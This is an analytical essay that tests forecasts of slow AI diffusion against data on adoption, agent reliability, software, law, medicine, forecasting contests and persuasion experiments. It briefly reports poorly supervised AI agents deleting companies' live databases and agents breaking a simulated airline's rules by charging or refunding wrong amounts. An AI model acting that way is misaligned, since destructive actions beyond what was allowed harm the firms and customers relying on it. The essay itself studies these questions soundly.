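The starting figure of 18% is rounded, so the estimate ranges from about 10 years, if the true figure was 17.5%, to about 17 years, if it was 18.5%. On the middle estimate, 90% of firms would be using AI by about 2036.

This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses only four months of a curve that lasts more than a decade, and the survey's readings moved between 17% and 20% over that period, so part of the rise may be chance. It also assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI. If half of them never did, the same data would imply that adoption takes about 10 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that lower ceiling. Bick and colleagues' longer series imply similar times, about 11 years for all adults and 15 years for use at work.

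Most importantly, the curve measures the number of users, so a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI. When applied to assisted work hours, the same method projects that AI will assist half of all work hours by some point between late 2033 and 2036. That would be quick compared with electricity, but firms might still have most of their reorganising to do.

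### What would refute "decades"

Narayanan and Kapoor ask for data on the intensity and type of use, but they do not say what intensity or type of use, or what level of productivity, would show the forecast to be wrong. The figures above could be used to propose a threshold.

"Decades" means at least two, so counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the forecast is for a transformation no earlier than about 2042. If AI changed the economy on a large scale by the end of 2032, it would have taken half that time, and the error would be too large to count as an ordinary miss around a median. A reasonable test for "a large scale" is that AI assists half of all work hours and has raised output per hour by about 12%. The 12% is half of the 25% gain found in the experiments, and assumes that gain holds across the economy. It is more than five times the gain that American executives expect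 between 2026 and 2028.

| Date | Work hours that AI assists | Rise in output per hour due to AI | Assisted hours if the present trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 (actual) | 6.3% | too small to see | 6.3% |
| End of 2028 (early warning) | 25% | about 6% | 11–14% |
| End of 2032 (forecast refuted) | 50% | about 12% | 27–41% |

The test needs to measure both hours and output. Hours could pass the threshold while output barely rose, as happened early in electrification, and that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Output could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, so economists would have to check that it rose most in the industries and firms that use AI most.

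AI agents could also make the count of assisted hours misleading. When an agent takes over a task completely, workers spend no time on it, so it drops out of a survey of assisted hours just when AI's effect on it is greatest. Researchers would then have to measure the work that agents do alone, as Epoch AI has begun to do with delegated tasks. If output per hour rose by 12% by 2032 and agents clearly accounted for the rise, the forecast would have failed even if assisted hours were well below half.

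The AI 2027 team's forecast could fail by the same measure. The team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, or by about 2035. If by then AI assisted a third of work hours and had raised output by a few per cent, most people would call it useful but not radically transformative, and the forecast would be wrong.

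## What slows adoption in high-stakes and professional work

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower forecast about tasks in which an error could do serious harm, such as diagnosing a patient, sentencing a defendant or driving a car. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". Economy-wide averages of AI adoption aren't a good test of this forecast, because they include much ordinary work in which a mistake does little harm. The forecast would fail if hospitals and courts handed their hardest decisions to AI first, even if average adoption rose slowly. It could still hold if AI took over most office work.

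Several obstacles support the forecast of slow adoption. Safety testing takes time, because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which a hospital will use a complex model. Regulators supervise some products, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices in the United States. A doctor who relies on a bad tool can face a malpractice suit. Unwritten knowledge and unreliable agents also slow adoption, as they do in the rest of the economy. A stronger model might overcome these last two obstacles, but it wouldn't change malpractice law.

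### Predictive models in courts and hospitals

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence in 2025 was their earlier list of about 50 ways institutions use statistics to predict something about a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of maltreatment, and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. Most of these institutions used techniques that were decades old, mainly regression, which fits a simple formula to a few hand-picked facts about each person. They rarely used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that diffusion in these areas lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons.

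"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the danger with a tool from Epic, a medical-records software company, that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records this was an excellent sign of sepsis, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat it. But a warning is useful only before the doctor has noticed the sepsis, when she hasn't yet prescribed antibiotics.

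The case explains why hospitals should be slow to adopt such a tool, but it doesn't show that they were, because they had already installed it before the fault became known. The list of 50 uses is weak evidence of caution, since an agency might keep an old regression model only because newer methods are hardly any better at predicting reoffending.

The AI Futures Project objects that these examples are outdated because they come from the 2010s, when predicting risk was one of the few things AI seemed useful for. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to approve it, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a language model's opinion only has to type a question. The team agrees that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but thinks doctors have found a different way to use AI. This is a good objection to the evidence, because the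 50 uses show how slowly institutions adopt AI when they have to make a formal decision about it, but not what their employees do without one.

### How dependable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues measured the capability-reliability gap more recently in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline from the τ-bench benchmark. The team excluded 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

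Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random. They used twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong) and safety. Their overall score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

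One of the measures shows how reliability differs from skill. If an agent completes a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)²:

- Five successes out of five, or none, give a score of 1.
- Four successes give 0.36.
- Three successes give 0.04.

Consistency is scored separately from success, so even an agent that always fails can get full marks for it. To see why this is useful, suppose that two agents both succeed 60% of the time. One always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100, so a company could give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so the company can't rely on it for any of them.

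Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although the models had become much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their results better. But their results were still erratic, and many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. When agents broke the airline's rules, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

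These results support the forecast, with some reservations. The researchers used two benchmarks, ran the agents in only one way on each, and relied on an AI model to judge safety. Outside readers also found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early version of the paper. Developers have released stronger models since the tests. Most importantly, this is the one obstacle that developers can work on directly. If they improved consistency as they have improved rule-following, the gap would close without any change in laws or professional habits.

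According to the paper, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable on its own. Rabanser and colleagues say that human review has allowed AI coding assistants to spread widely despite their imperfect reliability. The gap should therefore slow the unsupervised use of AI in dangerous tasks, but it gives much less reason to expect supervised use to spread slowly.

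### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Even a perfectly reliable AI may not speed up a job much if it does only part of it. Suppose that a job takes one day, and that AI does a share *s* of the work *a* times as fast. The rest of the job still takes 1 − *s* of a day, and the AI's share takes *s* ÷ *a*. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *a*).

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the time spent on the rest limits how much faster the whole job can get. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a lawyer spends 30% of her time drafting documents and AI makes drafting ten times as fast, her whole job becomes 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast. If AI made drafting instant, the figure would rise only to 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43.

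The table shows how much the whole job speeds up for several values of *s*. The values 9% and 61% are the lowest and highest estimates of the share of time software developers spend writing code, from research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
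|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 61% | 1.44 | 2.22 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The argument fails if AI takes over the remaining steps too. The limit on the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is AI's share of the work, so it rises from 1.43 to 10 as that share grows from 30% to 90%, and disappears when nothing remains for people to do. The formula therefore can't show that AI's effects will be small without separate evidence that people will keep their share of the work. The time people spend on their part may also change, since they may need longer to check the work once AI produces more of it, or a firm may reorganise so that it needs fewer checks.

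In his interview with Narayanan, Mounk objected that AI now rivals the best engineers at writing code. He said companies might therefore also introduce agents that choose which problems to solve and test the results, perhaps within three, five or ten years.

### Software

Software engineers have adopted AI faster than almost any other profession, and few regulations restrict their use of it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted coding agents by February 2026. If AI's effects are slow even in software engineering, the reason must be something other than regulation.

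Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A team decides what to build, writes the code, and then tests, delivers and maintains the result. Narayanan told Mounk that each layer is roughly a third of the work and that AI has compressed the coding layer. If coding is a third of the work, instant coding would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast. If AI already makes coding ten times as fast, the job is already 1.43 times as fast, and instant coding would add only another 5%. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better coding models to cause mass layoffs.

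In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested for this kind of bottleneck among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. They avoided comparisons with current non-users because many might be using AI privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone.

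With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that people can install).

The formula can be used to check Narayanan's estimate. If the increase in commits measures how much faster developers write code, then *a* is 2.8, and a 1.3-fold rise in releases implies that coding was about 36% of the job. If the increase in lines is the better measure, *a* is about 17 and the share is about 25%. Both shares are close to his estimate of a third. The check is rough, because releases vary in how much work they take and AI may write longer code than people do.

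Demirer and colleagues summarise the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. It measures how easily one input can replace another, and at 0 the inputs combine only in fixed proportions. Suppose that the code AI produces, *X*, and the human effort of reviewing it, *H*, have equal weight. Output is then (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Tripling the code without adding review effort raises output to 1.24, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26.

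The newest agents, which work alone, have not removed this limit so far. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents working alongside developers raised them by another 20%. These gains account for the whole 30% increase, so agents that work alone seem to have added very little. They are the tools most likely to take over the remaining steps, but developers have had less time to learn to use them.

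Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on several large marketplaces, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the growth.

Demirer doesn't treat the bottleneck as permanent. He told MIT Sloan that AI tools can also relieve later stages of a process, as long as those stages don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that people will keep the outer layers of the sandwich. They argue that once AI can make a decision, making that decision no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They also argue that society can keep people accountable through laws and norms, even if AI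 no longer needs them for technical reasons.

Their argument about harder decisions is difficult to test, because whatever AI can't yet do counts as the human layer. They could make it testable by predicting how many hours of human work a typical release will need. If those hours fell by 90% for software of similar complexity, it would be hard to argue that only the middle layer had shrunk. Their argument about accountability is partly a recommendation, so it supports a forecast only if companies and governments follow it.

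Employment figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software developers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, the profession would be about a quarter smaller than otherwise. In New York, employers must now say whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. As of late May 2026, only one company had reported that it did, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that companies may under-report, and that AI tends to reduce hiring before it causes dismissals.

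### Law

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this weak evidence that AI can practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, while much of a lawyer's work requires judgment and has no single correct answer.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, describe three obstacles to cheaper legal help. One is that American state laws prohibit non-lawyers from doing legal work, and it is unclear how these laws apply to AI. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits, it had to ask a court for protection from New York's rules. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the decision. A company offering the same help through a chatbot would face a similar risk.

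Another obstacle is that lawyers work against each other. In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents from its opponent, a process called discovery. Digital search could have made this cheaper, but lawyers also had far more documents to request and more ways to overwhelm an opponent with them. Among America's 200 largest companies, average yearly spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. AI could have the same effect if both sides use it to write more motions instead of finishing sooner.

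The remaining obstacle is the limited time of judges and clients. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, but judges have limited time to read it. AI judges would remove this limit, but Curl and colleagues oppose replacing human judges. They consider some human involvement necessary, which they call "a normative position and not an empirical claim". As with accountability in software, the last step stays with people because of a decision about who should do it.

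The evidence from law is stronger for slow benefits from AI than for slow diffusion. Curl and colleagues expect diffusion to be slow, but their argument about competition suggests that adoption could be fast. If one side's lawyers use AI to file twice as many motions, the other side has a strong reason to adopt it quickly. AI could then spread through the profession in a few years without making lawsuits any cheaper. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. That figure doesn't show how often they used it or for what, but it fits rapid adoption better than slow.

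### Medicine

The two sides disagree most visibly about how doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

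Both figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. One member of the AI Futures Project, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says he and a growing number of colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the AI whether they have missed anything. This is help with a clinical decision but not a second opinion on a diagnosis, so the same doctor could count as a user in one survey and not in the other. The different wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the surveys may also have reached different kinds of doctors. The Bay Area doctor says 76% feels right to him, but his colleagues are hardly typical.

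If the share of doctors who ask AI for diagnostic second opinions kept rising by one percentage point a year, it would take nearly 40 years to reach half. But that rate comes from only two data points, which are too few to show a trend, and both are older than the models doctors can use now.

Neither survey measured how often doctors act on an AI's answer without checking it, which matters most for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think doctors rarely do this. They say that the vast majority of doctors understand the difference between transcription and diagnosis, and that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage carelessness. They approve of using AI for second opinions, because even an unreliable AI can help a doctor find errors.

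The sepsis tool was also meant to catch what doctors had missed, but its false alarms overwhelmed them. A chatbot is less disruptive because the doctor decides when to ask it. But a doctor who finds that it is nearly always right may gradually stop forming her own opinion first. A survey that counts second opinions wouldn't detect that change.

### Whether the most aggressive adopters set the pace

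The AI Futures Project says its point about aggressive adopters also applies to the professions, where some people haven't waited for permission to use AI. Its examples are doctors who consult chatbots without asking their hospitals and lawyers who have had to apologise to courts for citing cases that an AI invented.

Aggressive adopters can set the pace when their competitors have to follow. Curl and colleagues write that Uber and Airbnb succeeded partly by accepting fines and growing so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise what they did. A law firm that used AI recklessly could put pressure on its rivals by charging less. Its clients might not notice any difference in quality, because legal work is hard to judge even after a case is over.

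In other cases, a reckless adopter makes others more cautious. If a hospital let AI diagnose patients without supervision and some of them died, neighbouring hospitals would not need to copy it, and the lawsuits would discourage them from doing so. Cruise, the self-driving car company that lost its licence, was an aggressive adopter whose pace other companies didn't follow. The AI Futures Project's objection is therefore strongest where customers like the product and the harm is hard to see.

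Patients are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project reports that people on Reddit advise one another to skip the doctor and ask ChatGPT. Self-diagnosis is a high-stakes task, but malpractice law and professional codes don't restrain patients, and no institution has to change before they can start. If millions of people replaced doctor visits with a chatbot within a few years, the forecast of slow adoption would fail in medicine, even if every hospital remained cautious.

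In their June essay on software, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss poorly supervised agents that deleted companies' live databases. They call these "man bites dog" stories, arguing that they spread because such carelessness is unusual. That may be true, but press coverage is a poor measure of how common something is, because reporters lose interest in events that happen every day. A lack of stories could mean either that the problem is rare or that it is routine.

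The essay includes some direct evidence on unsupervised coding, from developers who volunteered to have their sessions recorded. When users let an agent write code without reviewing it, the code introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Volunteers aren't a representative sample, and the figure measures how risky the practice is but doesn't show how common it is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this gap, writing that the ability to detect a rise in poorly supervised AI use in high-stakes tasks across the economy remains one of the most critical data needs.

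### Deciding in advance which tasks count

When others cite figures on AI use in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even in high-risk fields "most tasks are actually mundane". This may be a fair distinction, but it becomes an excuse if they can call any use mundane once it is common, because then nothing could prove their forecast wrong.

So far the distinction is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't invent it to explain away the figures on doctors, because their forecast was always about high-consequence tasks, not whole professions, and the same essay asked researchers to count high- and low-consequence uses separately. The distinction also leads to a testable prediction that transcription will spread quickly through medicine while AI diagnosis spreads slowly. The American Medical Association's figures agree with this, although they cover only two years.

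Narayanan and Kapoor haven't published a list of high-consequence tasks or a rule for making one. If most doctors came to ask AI for second opinions, or even stopped forming their own opinions, a defender could still call the use routine, which would be an ad hoc revision.

"Mundane" is also a poor substitute for "low-consequence". Transcribing a doctor's notes is mundane, but if the software records the wrong dose and nobody notices, the patient could die. What makes transcription fairly safe is that the doctor can read the note before anyone acts on it. A better definition would separate the danger of the task from the way people use AI in it:

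- A task is high-consequence if an undetected error in a single case could kill or seriously injure someone, deprive a person of liberty, or cost a household more than a year's income.
- People who know the work classify the tasks from malpractice claims and accident records, before anyone looks at how much AI they involve. The list then stays the same for the whole period of the forecast.
- A use is supervised only if a person checks the AI's output against other evidence before anyone acts on it. Clicking "approve" isn't enough. Researchers could insert known errors into practice cases and see whether the reviewers catch them.

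| High-consequence task | Supervised use | Unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a patient | A doctor examines the patient, then asks AI what she has missed | A doctor or patient acts on the AI's diagnosis alone |
| Recording a dose | A doctor compares the note with what she prescribed | Staff give the dose in a note that nobody has checked |
| Filing a legal brief | A lawyer reads every case the AI cites | A lawyer files the brief without looking up the cases |
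| Changing a bank's payment software | An engineer reviews and tests the AI's change | The bank runs the change without a review |

These categories could be used to set a limit on the forecast. If, by the end of 2032, ten years after ChatGPT's release, people were using AI without supervision in a quarter of cases for most of the tasks on the list, slow diffusion would no longer be the norm. The exact fraction is a matter of judgment, but it is better to choose one now than after the results are in.

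Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to say whether their forecast covers supervised use. Most of their reasons, including safety, liability and unreliable agents, apply mainly when nobody checks the AI's work, but their 2025 wording doesn't exclude supervised use. If three quarters of doctors really were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions in 2024, less than two years after its release, the forecast as worded was wrong about medicine before they published it.

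## The predictions about forecasting, persuasion and general assistants

Testing a forecast about adoption takes years of surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions about particular skills, which a contest between people and AI can test much sooner. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" (particularly teams, and especially those with simple automated tools) at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In the same month, Narayanan told Cotra what kind of personal assistant would change his mind about the speed of AI's effects.

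Narayanan and Kapoor give the same reason for both predictions. They believe that forecasting and persuasion, unlike chess, have a high *irreducible error*, or error caused by the randomness of the events themselves, and that people already perform close to this limit.

### How low a forecaster's error can go

A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *f*, her score is (1 − *f*)² if the event happens and *f*² if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is *p*, her expected score is

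*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The part *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible error, which she can do nothing about. Her own misjudgment adds (*f* − *p*)². Suppose that a candidate's true chance of winning is 0.7:

- A forecaster who says 0.7 expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the best possible score.
- A forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22.

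Being wrong by ten percentage points worsens the average score by only 0.01, so even a perfect forecaster would barely beat a good one. Such a small gap is also hard to detect. The forecaster who said 0.6 will get the better score whenever the candidate loses, which is 30% of the time. A contest would need about 340 independent questions like this one before the average gap was twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance.

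The floor of 0.21 also depends on what forecasters know. Suppose 0.7 is the right estimate for someone who has seen only the public polls, and a private poll is equally likely to raise the candidate's chance to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. Someone who sees the private poll has an expected score of ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.17. The election itself hasn't changed, so part of the 0.21 was irreducible only for people who lacked the poll.

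Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their guide, where they write that irreducible error is not a fixed number and that better polling and training can both improve forecasts. They think huge amounts of calculation help less in forecasting than in chess, because a trained team with simple tools can extract almost everything useful from the data once they are available.

This leaves out the work of finding the data. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board. For another question, the system monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. All of this material was public, but a person with fifty questions to answer is unlikely to read it. The author estimates that AI can do in half an hour what would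 take him a week. AI could therefore outperform people at forecasting because it reads faster, even if it reasons no better.

### Forecasting contests in 2025 and 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus ran the contest closest to the essay's wording from January to April 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters, known as Pros, answered 99 questions that AI systems also answered without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then combined the Pros into one team and the ten best AI systems into another, mostly by taking the median forecast. Because each team's forecasts were calculated from individual ones, the result doesn't show what ten experts could do if they worked out each answer together.

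The AI team scored −1.25, where zero would mean the teams were equal. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead could be due to chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03. The Pros did better in individual comparisons, where nine of the ten beat every AI system.

| Contest | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second quarter of 2025 | Pros, with forecasts pooled | Pros clearly ahead |
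| Metaculus, January to April 2026 | Ten Pros, with forecasts pooled | Pros slightly ahead, possibly by chance |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Superforecasters | No detectable difference |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Hundreds of individual entrants | AI first, second and fifth |

ForecastBench is a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which constantly renews its questions. It compares AI with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the institute found AI had reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026. Telling the Future points out that parity here means the difference was too small to detect.

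An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026. People had taken the top two places in the spring, and forecasters on the site had given an AI only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The win is impressive but weak evidence about this prediction. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the top rankings, and the human entrants did not compete in teams.

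Preseen's profits are even weaker evidence. One of its developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. An AI can search hundreds of markets for bad prices and bet before anyone corrects them. To profit this way, it has to beat the other bettors in those markets, but not a team of experts. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the result because his AI had already made the easy profits.

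Researchers have also claimed that AI beat human forecasters on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, argues against trusting these results because information about the outcome can leak into the test. In one case, an AI scored 0.0934 on 177 questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. But the researchers had calibrated only the AI's forecasts, adjusting them so that events it called 70% likely would happen about 70% of the time. Without the adjustment, the AI scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

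The 2025 essay did not settle how much to allow for people's poor calibration. A formula that adjusts a crowd's probabilities is about as simple as an automated tool can be. This example therefore suggests that if AI leads only because of its calibration, a human team should be allowed the same formula before anyone declares the prediction wrong.

The prediction has held so far, though narrowly, because AI has matched the Pros but not outperformed them. Parity is what one would expect if people are already near the limit, but also if a steadily improving AI is about to overtake them. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote AI 2027, calls the prediction "a great test case" and says he has found no decisive refutation of it. If AI levels off near the best people, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor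 may also be right about persuasion and research. He expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

It would help to define "geopolitical", since the word limits what the forecasting prediction covers. The summer Cup included questions about hantavirus cases and the price of oil, according to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*. In the Metaculus tournament, the AI team did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no questions, which include many about elections, though there were too few of either type to be sure. A defender of the prediction could fairly ask for a contest on politics alone. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has begun to compare experts with three AI companies on the same events.

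The prediction needs a numerical threshold for "meaningfully." It could count as wrong if an AI team beats a team of Pros by ten points on political questions in two consecutive tournaments, with chance ruled out both times. Ten points is half the lead the Pros had in 2025.

It would be less fair to defend a failed prediction by switching to a different kind of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers need answers to such questions, but the 2025 prediction was about forecasting events.

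### Biology, tools and the human limit

Alexander made a more general objection in the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay. He agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. People evolved on the African savanna, where there was no selection for the most accurate possible forecasts. Human forecasting has also kept improving. In 1980, the best forecasters might have seemed to be professional pundits; by 2010 they were individual superforecasters, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters. He likewise sees no reason why persuasion should stop at the human level, since someone who knew only her own village could not have predicted that anyone would be as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

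Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander has missed their main point, which is that biology doesn't set the limits of human ability. They count knowledge, training and tools, including AI, as part of that ability; a prehistoric human, for example, would lack the knowledge to predict an election. They say that improvements in AI will often also improve the abilities of the people it competes with.

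This answers the argument about evolution. The improvement in forecasting since 1980 fits the "normal technology" view, because it came from better methods rather than better brains. But it doesn't show that human forecasters are now near their limit. If each earlier generation's best forecasters left room for improvement, today's may too.

Counting AI as a human tool also undermines the test, because a team with access to the best AI forecaster can always copy its answer. The AI could then never beat the team by much, however good it became. The 2025 wording avoids this problem by allowing people only *simple* tools. If AI overtook such teams, a defender who then gave them the same AI would be making an ad hoc revision.

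A useful test is to give people the AI and compare their performance with that of the AI alone. People are contributing something if they do better than they would by copying the AI, and otherwise they aren't, at least in forecasting. This comparison matters more for control than the original one, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on people having something to add.

Forecasting better than people wouldn't give an AI access to anything, so the failure of this prediction would not directly undermine control. The danger is that people would come to defer to the AI. In their interview, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a world in which human chief executives are nominally in charge but must let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Narayanan says "we're definitely headed for that world", over decades, but isn't sure it is a safety risk. He compares it with businesses' need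 for internet access today. The comparison is only partly convincing, since companies don't get their decisions from the internet. A board that can't judge its AI's advice can still overrule it, but would rarely have a good reason to.

### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 donation

The essay explains why it limits its other prediction to acts against a person's self-interest. An earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, had tested AI's persuasiveness partly by asking people whether they believed a claim, so they gave up nothing by being persuaded. In another test, people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people often give to charity anyway, so the result might be poor evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

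*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or AI persuader, without being told which, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

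| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to it.

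When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

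This weakens the reason for the prediction, even though the experiments were about opinions and not self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor treat slowness as a human weakness that rarely matters outside games like chess, but it mattered a great deal in these experiments. They said it was unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience, and a defender of their view might ask for a similar allowance for slow typing, but that would discount almost all of AI's lead.

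A better defence is that the essay's prediction was about teams of people with simple tools. In these experiments, people worked alone and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge may have slowed them down. A team of campaigners with a library of prepared answers might close much of the gap, and researchers could easily test this.

The remaining experiment compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 to keep or give away, and neither the canvassers nor the AI still had a detectable effect.

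Donating a pound is against a person's interest in the narrow sense that it leaves her slightly poorer, but if she cares about the charity's work, she may get more satisfaction from giving it than from keeping it. The sum is also a twentieth of the one the essay had already dismissed. So Narayanan and Kapoor can set this result aside, and doing so is not an ad hoc revision because they stated the condition before anyone ran the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the donation as low-stakes.

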